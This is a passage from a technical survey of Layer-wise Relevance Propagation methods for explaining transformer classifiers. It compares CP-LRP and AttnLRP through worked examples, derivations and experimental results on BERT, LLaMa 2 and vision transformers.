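of its expected value with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $z_u-z_l$ is the width of the range. With a width of 1, about 185 copies guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for a given input with 95% probability. The error of averaged gradients also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, but from a starting width that depends on the weights.

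The guarantee is much weaker for other rules. For the αβ-rule with $\beta>0$ and $n$ layers, the width is at most $2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$. This bound doesn't depend on the weights either, but with $\beta=1$ and 12 layers it is about 12.6 million, too wide to be useful in practice. The bound for the γ-rule also grows exponentially with depth, and it holds only if γ is large enough to limit the effect of negative contributions. All these bounds apply to relevance that starts at 1 at the output, whereas ordinary LRP starts with the logit, which depends on the weights and changes from copy to copy.

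For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Binder and colleagues computed two separate averages over noisy copies and measured the distance between them. For ResNet-50, with 100 copies per average, the median distance was 655 times as large for squared gradients as for the positive-only rule. Most of this gap comes from the different scales of the two methods. After all averages were rescaled to the same length, the ratio was 3.1. For the αβ-rule with $\beta=1$, the ratio was 1.3, and there was no advantage with only 25 copies. The tests covered only image models, including one transformer.

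Binder and colleagues regard independence from the weights as a form of robustness, and use it to explain why LRP attributions change so little when researchers randomise a network's upper layers. Sixt and Landgraf consider the same insensitivity a failure, because an explanation of a model ought to change when the model does. Fast convergence does not show which view is right, since a method that gave every token the same share would converge after a single copy without explaining anything.

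## Treating attention weights and normalisation as constants

The basic LRP rules apply only to sums in which each term comes from one input. An attention head computes a sum, but each term is the product of an attention weight and a value, and both depend on the input. In the earlier example, "not" contributed $0.40\times3=1.2$ to a head's output. Part of this 1.2 is due to the value vector of "not", and part to the query and key that produced the weight of 0.40. The 1.2 also depends on the other tokens, because the softmax divides by a total that depends on their scores. The basic rules give no way to split the 1.2 among all of these. LayerNorm has the same problem, because it divides each coordinate of a token by a standard deviation that depends on all 768 coordinates.

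The simplest solution is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. Attention and normalisation then become linear, so the basic rules apply again. Ali and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and later papers call their method CP-LRP.

### An early use: ranking attention heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) had already used LRP on transformers for a narrower purpose, to find out which attention heads matter in a translation model. The model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads. For each word of the translation, they ran LRP from the highest logit back only as far as the encoder layer they were studying. They added up the relevance of each head's output neurons, normalised the result over the heads of the layer, and averaged it over a set of sentences.

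Their rules came from work by Ding and colleagues on an earlier translation model. They apply LRP-0 to sums. In a product, each factor gets a share of the relevance in proportion to its value, so the factors of $2\times3=6$ get 2.4 and 3.6. This conserves relevance, but the split is arbitrary. If the network computed 6 as $20\times0.3$, the shares would be 5.91 and 0.09. The rule also fails for factors such as 0.5 and −0.5, because it divides by their sum, which is zero. The rules also ignore non-linear activation functions.

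In each layer, LRP ranked a few heads far above the others. Many of these had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to the object of a verb. The top head in the first layer attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word of the sentence in 66% of cases, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words.

A separate experiment supports the ranking. Voita and colleagues continued training the model with a penalty on the number of active heads, and the heads with a recognisable function were the last to disappear. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. But the researchers used LRP only to rank heads and didn't propagate relevance back to the input words, so the experiment can't show whether the rules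 would have divided relevance sensibly among those words.

### How Gradient×Input loses conservation in attention

Ali and colleagues wanted attributions for the input tokens, so they had to follow relevance all the way down. They began with Gradient×Input, which equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks, and asked which parts of a transformer break its conservation. For a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, the chain rule turns Gradient×Input into a propagation rule:

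$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_j\frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

This makes it possible to check each type of layer separately, by comparing the total relevance of its inputs with that of its outputs.

For an attention head, let $x_i$ be the tokens that supply the keys and values, and $x'_j$ those that supply the queries. (In BERT these are the same tokens in different roles.) The multiplication by $W^V$ is an ordinary linear layer, so the analysis leaves it out. With $q_{ij}$ for the attention score between token $i$ and query $j$, the result is

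$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The covariance is over the tokens, with the attention weights of query $j$ as probabilities. It is positive when the head gives high scores to tokens with large values. Any covariance that affects the output breaks conservation. One covariance comes from the keys and the other from the queries. The paper's formula assumes that scores and tokens average to zero, but its appendix derives the same two covariances without that assumption.

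In this example, two tokens have one coordinate each, $x=(\ln 3,\,0)=(1.099,\,0)$, and the scores and values both equal $x$. The query is fixed for now. The exponentials of the scores are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is $0.75\times1.099=0.824$.

Increasing $x_1$ raises this output by increasing both the first token's value, which contributes 0.75 to the derivative, and the weight on that value, which contributes $0.75\times(1.099-0.824)=0.206$. Gradient×Input multiplies the total of 0.956 by 1.099 and gives $x_1$ a relevance of 1.050. The second token gets 0 because its value is 0. The relevances sum to 1.050 for an output of 0.824, and the excess of 0.226 equals one covariance term.

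Gradient×Input can also understate the output. If the scores equal $-x$, the head attends mostly to the smaller value. The weights become 0.25 and 0.75 and the output 0.275, but Gradient×Input sums to only 0.048. An explanation can therefore overstate one head's contribution and nearly omit another's, depending on whether each head gives more weight to large or small values. The discrepancy disappears when all scores are equal or when a head puts all its weight on one token, because the covariance is then zero.

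### How it loses conservation in LayerNorm

For the core of LayerNorm, without the learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$, Ali and colleagues derive

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

Since $\epsilon$ is normally tiny, the bracket is close to zero. Even with $\epsilon=0.01$ and a variance of 1, only about 1% of the relevance remains.

Suppose LayerNorm receives the vector $(3,1)$. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so the output is $(1,-1)$. We want to explain the first output. Small changes to the input have no effect on it, because any two numbers with the larger one first normalise to $(1,-1)$. Both derivatives are therefore zero, so Gradient×Input gives $(0,0)$. If we hold the divisor at 1, the first output is $x_1-\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}=\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}$. The derivatives are then 0.5 and −0.5, and multiplying them by the inputs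 gives $(1.5,-0.5)$, which sums to the first output, 1.

With more than two coordinates, the individual relevances usually aren't zero, but they still cancel. For $(3,1,-1)$, the first output is 1.22, and Gradient×Input gives 0.31, −0.20 and −0.10, which sum to zero up to rounding. They cancel because multiplying all the coordinates by the same positive number leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged. The derivative in that direction is therefore zero, and the sum of Gradient×Input equals this derivative. BERT applies LayerNorm after each residual connection, so relevance can't bypass it through the residual connection.

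### The two rules and the detach trick

CP-LRP replaces the propagation rule in these two places. In the attention head, it treats the weights $A_{ji}$ from query position $j$ to token $i$ as the fixed weights of a linear layer:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}\,x_i}{\sum_{i'}A_{ji'}\,x_{i'}}\,R(y_j).$$

All the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys. In the example, $x_1$ now gets 0.824, the whole output. Arras and colleagues point out that this is the "signal-take-all" rule from earlier work on recurrent networks, which multiply a signal by a gate that controls how much of it passes. The rule assigns all the relevance of the product to the signal.

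In LayerNorm, the constant divisor cancels and only the subtraction of the mean remains:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac1N\right)}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\left(\delta_{i'j}-\frac1N\right)}\,R(y_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Ali and colleagues describe $N$ as the number of tokens, but LayerNorm in BERT averages over the coordinates of a single token, so $N$ is 768 there. For $(3,1)$ the rule gives the $(1.5,-0.5)$ from above.

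Nobody has to program these formulas. Deep-learning libraries record each calculation in a computation graph and go back through it to find derivatives. Detaching a quantity from the graph keeps its value but makes the library treat it as a constant. Gradient×Input on the altered graph then gives the same result as the two rules:

```
# attention head
A = softmax(Q @ K.T / sqrt(d_k))
Y = detach(A) @ V

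# LayerNorm, over the coordinates of one token
centred = x - mean(x)
std = sqrt(mean(centred**2) + eps)
y = gamma * centred / detach(std) + beta

# explanation
backward(logit[c])
relevance = sum_over_coordinates(embedding * embedding.grad)
```

The forward pass computes the same numbers as before, so the prediction doesn't change.

This code still uses the ordinary derivative for the activation function in the feed-forward block. Arras and colleagues note that the first implementations had no LRP rule there. At an input of 1, for example, GELU's slope exceeds its ratio of output to input, so a relevance of 0.84 above the activation becomes 1.08 below it. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) added a rule that passes relevance through in proportion to the activation, implemented by replacing `gelu(z)` with `z * detach(gelu(z) / z)`. They applied the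 complete method to text classifiers built on RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5.

The method is easy to get wrong without noticing. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) adapts LRP to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. It warns that a single normalisation layer without the detach step forces each token's total relevance to zero and raises no error. This can happen in a popular library of vision models because some of its normalisation layers have their own code, so changing the standard layer doesn't affect them. The resulting map can still look plausible, since values that sum to zero still have a maximum. The HiLRP program therefore stops if it finds an unmodified normalisation layer. Comparing the sum of the relevances with the logit would also reveal the mistake.

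### The experiments of 2022

Ali and colleagues presented their results at ICML in July 2022, before AttnLRP and Mask-LRP existed. They first checked conservation on a sentiment classifier for SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and on a graph transformer that recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, with each image cut into small connected patches. For every example, they plotted the model's output against the sum of the input relevances.

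With CP-LRP, the relevance scores summed to nearly the model's output. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining deviations to biases, though the missing rule for the activation function may also have contributed. With Gradient×Input, the sums were much further from the output, and on MNIST they tended to fall as the output rose. GAE and rollout didn't conserve relevance on SST-2 either, but neither method is meant to divide the logit into shares.

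The perturbation tests covered seven text datasets and two graph datasets (MNIST and a set of molecules). For texts, the first test starts from a row of "unknown" tokens and plots the probability of the correct class as the original tokens are inserted, so a larger area under the curve is better. The second test removes tokens from lowest to highest absolute relevance and measures the squared change in the logits, so a smaller change is better.

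The table shows three of the text datasets. IMDB contains full-length film reviews, and the hate-speech dataset contains tweets. The last three rows show CP-LRP with only the attention rule, only the LayerNorm rule, and both.

| Method | Adding: IMDB | Adding: SST-2 | Adding: hate speech | Removing: IMDB | Removing: SST-2 | Removing: hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 2.16 | 3.97 | 9.12 |
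| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 1.04 | 2.43 | 6.55 |
| GAE | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 7.40 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.87 | 2.10 | 6.69 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.77 | 2.02 | 6.43 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.69 | 1.78 | 5.02 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.65 | 1.56 | 4.88 |

The full method had the best result on all nine datasets in both tests. Gradient×Input did better than its poor conservation would suggest, beating GAE on six of the nine datasets in the first test. A ranking can evidently be useful even if the scores behind it don't add up to the output.

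Most of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm rule. In the first test, it accounts for at least 79% of the gain over Gradient×Input on every dataset and nearly all of it on SST-2. On its own, the attention rule was slightly worse than Gradient×Input on IMDB and the molecules in the first test, and worse on three datasets in the second. It helps more when combined with the LayerNorm rule. On SST-2, the combination reduces the error in the second test from 1.78 with the LayerNorm rule alone to 1.56. These experiments therefore strongly support holding the divisor constant, but give much weaker support for holding the attention weights constant.

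The evidence has other limits. The tables give no margins of error, so differences in the third decimal place mean little. The text classifiers used token embeddings from BERT and were 81.3% accurate on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB, so the SST-2 classifier misjudged almost a fifth of the reviews. Both tests also fill the text with "unknown" tokens, so the usual objection to perturbation tests applies.

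Ali and colleagues also used the method to test whether names affect a public DistilBERT sentiment classifier. They explained the difference between its positive and negative logits for film reviews and ranked the names by relevance. Female and male names had similar distributions overall. The names that contributed most to a "positive" classification were mostly those of Western men, such as "lee" and "barry", while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among those that contributed most to a "negative" one.

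The usual alternative is to insert different names into a template sentence and compare the outputs. Ali and colleagues argue that such sentences may be unlike the training data and produce unstable predictions. But the template test shows directly whether a name changes the output, whereas their finding depends on the attributions being right. I would use CP-LRP to find names that seem to affect the output, then swap those names in real reviews to check whether the output changes.

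### What constant weights hide

The main objection to CP-LRP is that it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attention weights, queries and keys all get zero relevance.

Treating the attention weights as constants ignores the influence of tokens on those weights. Suppose we add to the two-token example a third token that supplies the query. Its value of 1 multiplies the scores, so the weights remain 0.75 and 0.25. If we set this token to 0, both scores become 0, the weights become equal, and the output falls from 0.824 to 0.549. The third token therefore accounts for a third of the output, yet CP-LRP assigns it no relevance. Gradient×Input assigns it 0.226, but this brings the total to 1.28, further from the output than before. The excess relevance that Ali and colleagues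 wanted to remove therefore partly reflects the tokens' real influence on the attention weights.

In BERT, every token also supplies a value and has a residual connection, so a token that mainly directs attention can still get some relevance, but it gets none for directing attention. If "not" changed the prediction for "not a bad film" mainly by making other positions attend to "bad", CP-LRP would understate its importance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by also sending relevance through the attention weights and the softmax. However, You and colleagues later found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out scores on BERT.

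A less familiar weakness of the LayerNorm rule is that adding the same constant to every coordinate changes the relevances but not the output. For example, $(3,1)$ and $(13,11)$ give the same output because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, but their relevances are $(1.5,-0.5)$ and $(6.5,-5.5)$. Both pairs sum to 1, but the values in the second are much larger in magnitude. LayerNorm works on one token at a time, so this doesn't move relevance directly between tokens. However, it changes the split among the token's coordinates, which can affect how the layers below divide relevance among the tokens.

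These simplifications allow CP-LRP to produce attributions that roughly add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues describe this as the basic trade-off. Gradient methods don't simplify the model, but they explain how the logit would respond to small changes rather than the logit itself. CP-LRP explains the logit of a simplified model that gives the same output as the original for this input. It therefore measures only how much each token's content contributed, given the model's attention weights.

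In recent experiments on images, Nishankar and colleagues found that the relevances summed to 0.82 of the logit when they treated the attention weights as constants, compared with 0.29 when they sent relevance through the softmax. On a standard vision transformer, however, the softmax version was better at locating the object in the picture. They still chose constant weights as their default because they wanted a decomposition of the logit. Someone who only needs to find the most important tokens might reasonably choose the softmax version.

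## Sending relevance through the attention weights

CP-LRP assigns all of a head's relevance to the values, so a token gets no relevance for its effect on the attention weights. AttnLRP assigns part of the relevance to the attention weights and propagates it back through the softmax to the queries and keys. This requires a rule for products and a rule for the softmax, and critics dispute both. It is still unclear whether AttnLRP is better than CP-LRP for BERT-type classifiers.

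### The rules of AttnLRP

Outside the attention heads, AttnLRP works like CP-LRP with a rule for the activation function. Linear layers use the ε-rule, and the bias absorbs its share of the relevance. Activation functions and the division by the standard deviation in LayerNorm pass relevance on unchanged.

Ali and colleagues introduced the constant divisor as a heuristic, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion. A first-order expansion of a layer has a part that depends on the inputs and a constant part, which acts like a bias. The relevance of the first part goes to the inputs, and the rest goes to the constant. Expanding LayerNorm at the actual input would assign almost all the relevance to the constant, which is how Gradient×Input loses relevance there. Achtibat and colleagues therefore expand around zero and assign no relevance to the constant.

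For a product of two factors, AttnLRP gives each factor half:

$$R(u)=R(v)=\tfrac12 R(uv).$$

The justification is that setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, so the Shapley method treats them alike. Both $2\times3$ and $20\times0.3$ now split into 3 and 3, whereas the proportional rule in Voita and colleagues' translation study gave quite different shares. The output of an attention head is a sum of products of weights $A_{ji}$ and values $V_{ip}$. The ε-rule first divides the relevance among the products, and each product then splits its share:

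$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp}+\varepsilon}R(O_{jp}),\qquad R(V_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp}+\varepsilon}R(O_{jp}).$$

Here $O_{jp}$ is coordinate $p$ of the output at position $j$. Without the 2 in the denominator, the weights and the values would each get the full relevance, and the total would double.

The softmax rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual input. For one query with scores $z_i$ and weights $A_i$, it is

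$$R(z_i)=z_i\Big(R(A_i)-A_i\sum_k R(A_k)\Big).$$

The bracket compares the relevance of a token's attention weight with what it would be if relevance were proportional to attention. If all the values are the same, the two are equal and no score gets any relevance, which makes sense because changing the weights wouldn't change the output. Each score is a sum of products of query and key coordinates, so the product rule applies again and gives half of the score's relevance to the query and half to the key.

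### Where the relevance goes in the two-token example

The two tokens from the earlier example have scores and values of $x=(\ln 3,0)=(1.099,0)$, attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and an output of 0.824. The query is constant, so the key gets all the relevance of its score. The second token has a value of 0 and contributes nothing to the output. The product rule therefore gives 0.412 to the value of the first token and 0.412 to its attention weight. The softmax rule passes on

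$$1.099\times(0.412-0.75\times0.412)=0.113$$

to the first score. The second score gets nothing because it is zero. The first token's total is $0.412+0.113=0.525$, and 0.299 of the output is missing.

The constant in the softmax expansion absorbed the missing relevance. The derivative of the first weight with respect to its score is $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$, and multiplying by the score gives 0.206. The remaining 0.544 of the 0.75 weight is the constant, so the constant receives 73% of the 0.412, which is 0.299. Of the 0.544, 0.5 is the weight the token would have if both scores were zero, and 0.044 is approximation error.

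Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is legitimate. With $N$ tokens and all scores at zero, the softmax still gives each token a weight of $1/N$, so that part shouldn't be attributed to any input. LayerNorm and products return zero when their inputs are zero. The argument is reasonable, but the Taylor expansion alone doesn't show that the loss is legitimate. It allows any reference point, as Sixt and Landgraf showed for deep Taylor decomposition in general, and AttnLRP uses the input for one operation and zero for another.

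| Method | Value path | Softmax path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.824 | 0.226 | 1.050 |
| CP-LRP | 0.824 | 0 | 0.824 |
| AttnLRP | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.525 |

The numbers for AttnLRP are exactly half of those for Gradient×Input. This holds for any attention head with a constant query, because the softmax rule is itself Gradient×Input and the product rule only halves the result. If the query also comes from a token, a second halving applies where query and key meet. A programmer can therefore implement the attention rules by halving two gradients:

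```
def half(t):                 # same value, half the gradient
    return t / 2 + detach(t / 2)

A = softmax(half(Q @ K.T) / sqrt(d_k))
Y = half(A @ V)
```

AttnLRP therefore keeps some of the distortion that Ali and colleagues found in Gradient×Input. When the scores were $-x$ instead of $x$, the output was 0.275, but Gradient×Input assigned only 0.048 of relevance and AttnLRP assigns 0.024. The first head's output is three times as large as the second's, but its relevance is 22 times as large under both methods.

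How much relevance a head loses depends on the covariance between its scores and its values. The relevances sum to half of the output plus half of the covariance term, which was 0.226 in the example. If a head puts all its weight on one token, the covariance is zero and half the relevance disappears. If the constant is negative, the total grows. Suppose 99 of 100 tokens have scores and values of zero, and one token has a score of 3 and a positive value. That token's weight is 0.17, and the softmax path passes on 2.5 times the relevance it receives. The relevances then sum to 1.75 times the head's output. Because these losses and gains differ between heads, they change how much each head counts compared with other heads and with the residual connection, which passes on all its relevance.

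AttnLRP assigns relevance to tokens that direct attention, which was the reason for sending relevance through the softmax. In the version of the example where a third token supplies the query, setting that token to zero lowered the output by 0.275. CP-LRP assigns that token zero relevance. AttnLRP assigns it 0.057, which has the right sign but is only about a fifth of the effect.

### Softmax rules that conserve relevance

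To keep the missing relevance in the explanation, later work by Voita and colleagues (2021) spreads the constant's share evenly over the scores. In the example, this adds 0.149 to each score, so the first gets 0.263, the second gets 0.149, and the total is again 0.824.

The second score is zero but now has a relevance of 0.149, which causes a problem at the next step down. In a real head, a score of zero may be the sum of products such as 1 and −1. The ε-rule divides by that sum plus ε, so with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ the two products receive relevances of about 149,000 and −149,000. The first LRP method of Chefer and colleagues passes relevance through the softmax unchanged, as if it were an activation function, and can fail in the same way when an attention weight with nonzero relevance belongs to a score near zero.

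Achtibat and colleagues tried both rules on LLaMa 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, using a question about a text on Mount Everest. The relevances ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$ and the heatmaps looked random, while the relevances from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. This is only one example, but they saw similar instabilities in preliminary experiments and therefore left these variants out of their main tests.

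A third option is to drop the constant and divide by the input-dependent part alone. In the example, this passes on the full 0.412 for the first attention weight. But for the second weight, 0.25, the input-dependent part is −0.206. Dividing by a negative number reverses the signs, so the first score would receive positive relevance for a weight that it lowers. CP-LRP avoids these problems because it sends no relevance through the softmax, so it remains the simplest stable way to conserve relevance in a head.

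### Tests by the developers

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing tokens or pixels with zeros in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and taking the area between the two logit curves. A larger area is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. For question answering, they instead measured plausibility as the share of cases in which the highest-ranked token belonged to the correct answer.

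The models were a vision transformer (ViT-B-16), LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its feed-forward blocks, and Flan-T5 has an encoder and a decoder. Only the ImageNet and IMDB results concern classification. The IMDB classifier is a frozen LLaMa 2 with one trained linear layer on top and is 93% accurate.

| Method | ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | IMDB, LLaMa 2 | Next word, LLaMa 2 | Answers, Mixtral | Answers, Flan-T5 |
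|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best faithfulness score in every test. The standard errors were at most 0.05 for the two classification tasks, so its lead over CP-LRP on IMDB is far larger than the standard errors. On Mixtral, however, AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, did better on one measure of plausibility. It scored 0.83 for the overlap between all positively scored tokens and the answer, while AttnLRP scored 0.72.

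The ImageNet results provide little evidence about the softmax, because CP-LRP is almost as good as AttnLRP once it uses the γ-rule. Replacing the ε-rule in the convolutional and feed-forward layers raises CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the remaining changes that turn it into AttnLRP add only 0.13. Results were similar for two larger vision transformers, where AttnLRP beat CP-LRP with the γ-rule by 0.20 and 0.07. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in such models if speed matters. They had to search for good values of γ and warn that other models may need different ones.

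For the language models, Achtibat and colleagues switched from CP-LRP to AttnLRP one type of layer at a time. On IMDB, the new attention rules raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09. The rest of the gain, up to 2.50, came from the feed-forward blocks. LLaMa 2 multiplies two vectors there, one of which acts as a gate, and the product rule splits the relevance equally between them. Ali and colleagues hadn't discussed such gates, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by treating the gate as a constant. On Mixtral, the attention rules account for 0.20 of the total gain of 0.46, and the rest comes from the gates and the routing between blocks.

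Achtibat and colleagues didn't test BERT. It has no gates or routing, so only the gain from the attention rules could carry over to it. The closest evidence is the substantial rise from 1.72 to 2.09 on IMDB and a rise from 0.90 to 0.94 on Flan-T5, which also lacks gates in these tests.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to queries, keys and individual neurons. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to Phi-1.5, a small language model, and found a neuron that contributed to completing "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched this neuron off and amplified one related to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. AttnLRP can therefore find neurons that affect the model's output, though the paper gives only a few hand-picked cases.

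*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) later tested how well AttnLRP and other methods rank the components that a language model needs for a task. The paper's own method, which learns its ranking by training, did significantly better than AttnLRP and the other baselines. The test ranked attention heads and other internal parts, so it gives little evidence about how well AttnLRP ranks words.

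### The leave-one-out critique

You et al. compare AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores. They object to the product rule on theoretical grounds and to the softmax rule on empirical grounds.

The theoretical objection is that the product rule violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. For example, $y=x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to $x_1x_2$, which it then splits equally, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 6 each. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The leave-one-out scores are 24 for every input in both cases.

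To show the effect in a trained network, You et al. removed the softmax from attention, which leaves the product $QK^\top V$. They built two equivalent classifiers of handwritten digits with shared weights, one computing $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$. The AttnLRP attributions of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Passing the invariance test evidently doesn't make an attribution agree with leave-one-out, since Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions for both versions, as its theory guarantees, but had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores.

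The empirical objection comes from tests on BERT classifiers fine-tuned on SST and IMDB. For each text, You et al. computed the correlation between the attributions and the leave-one-out scores for the predicted logit. They also ran perturbation tests in both orders, most relevant tokens first and least relevant first. A larger gap between the two curves indicates better attributions.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
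|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does on SST, but on IMDB the difference is only 0.01. You et al. suggest that this is because words in longer reviews are more strongly correlated. They also write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in perturbation tests, but their table shows this only for SST. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better, with the larger gap.

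You et al. then replaced the AttnLRP attention rules with those of CP-LRP in only some layers. On SST, changing the first six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29, while changing the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly more than changing all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule harms the explanations mainly in the middle and later layers.

The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Changing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but changing only the last two lowered it to 0.20. Changing the last two also widened the gap in the perturbation test from 6.36 to 6.67, so the same change can improve one measure and worsen the other.

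You et al. offer two explanations for errors in the softmax rule. The first is that the rule spreads relevance evenly when all scores are close to zero, even though removing a token would then have little effect. But AttnLRP multiplies by the score, so a score near zero receives almost no relevance. This explanation therefore fits the rules that redistribute the constant better than it fits AttnLRP.

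Their second explanation, that a first-order expansion is inaccurate for large changes, is sound. Suppose two tokens each have a score of 20, and their values are 1 and 0. Each weight is then 0.5, and so is the output. Setting the first score to zero lowers the output by almost exactly 0.5, yet AttnLRP assigns that score 2.5 and the other −2.5. The two errors cancel, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal them.

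Switching to CP-LRP removes the softmax path and also doubles the relevance that goes to the values, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the softmax. A version that gives half the relevance to the values and discards the other half would separate the two effects.

### What defenders of AttnLRP can answer

The objection gives no reason to prefer CP-LRP, because LRP in general can violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown that rearranging a network's ReLUs can change its LRP attributions. The softmax also prevents regrouping the products in a standard transformer, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Achtibat and colleagues state the product rule for any number of factors, and applying it to $x_1x_2x_3$ as one operation gives each input 8, the same as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The example still shows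 that equal splitting is partly a convention, because the result depends on which steps count as one operation.

Whether leave-one-out is the right standard matters more. Its advantage is that it directly measures how the model's output changes when a token is removed, without any propagation rule. But it removes only one token at a time. If a review contains two phrases that are each enough for a positive verdict, removing either one changes little, so both get low scores. Leave-one-out also counts joint effects more than once, as with "not" and "bad" in the film review. In the product above, the scores sum to 72 for an output of 24. A method that divides the logit into shares can't match such scores in general, and isn't designed to.

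The perturbation results support this defence. Leave-one-out rankings produced smaller gaps than either version of LRP, and on IMDB the gaps were less than half as large. If agreement with leave-one-out were the same as faithfulness, leave-one-out itself should have done best. The comparison on IMDB is imperfect because You and colleagues removed chunks of 16 tokens there, while the leave-one-out scores came from single tokens. On SST they removed single tokens throughout, and leave-one-out still did slightly worse than both versions of LRP.

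You et al. rescaled every list of attributions to sum to one, which could also explain some of the low correlations if they divided by the plain sum. Dividing by a positive total doesn't affect a correlation, but dividing by a negative total reverses its sign. Negative totals may be more common with AttnLRP than with CP-LRP, because AttnLRP doesn't keep the total close to the logit.

None of this shows that AttnLRP is better for BERT. Its gap is slightly larger on SST but smaller on IMDB, and You and colleagues give no margins of error. AttnLRP clearly won on IMDB in its developers' tests, but those tests used LLaMa 2 and replaced the removed tokens with zeros instead of using an attention mask. Leave-one-out is the better choice for finding out what would happen without a certain word, because it measures this directly. For dividing up a BERT classifier's logit, the current evidence gives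 little reason to accept AttnLRP's loss of relevance, unless the role of queries and keys is itself of interest.

### Relevance for positions

Word order reaches a transformer through positional encodings, and Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods ignored them. BERT adds a position vector $P_i$ to each token vector $E_i$. If the sum $z_i=P_i+E_i$ has relevance $R(z_i)$, their rule gives the position

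$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

in each coordinate, and the token gets the rest. With $E=0.6$, $P=0.2$ and a relevance of 0.4, the token gets 0.3 and the position 0.1. A method that reports only the token's share loses the 0.1. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer that also adds position vectors to its input, positions received 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance.

For BERT, this loss is easy to avoid because users usually attribute the logit to the summed vectors, and that attribution already includes the relevance of the positions. The split then matters only for showing how much of a token's relevance comes from its position in the text.

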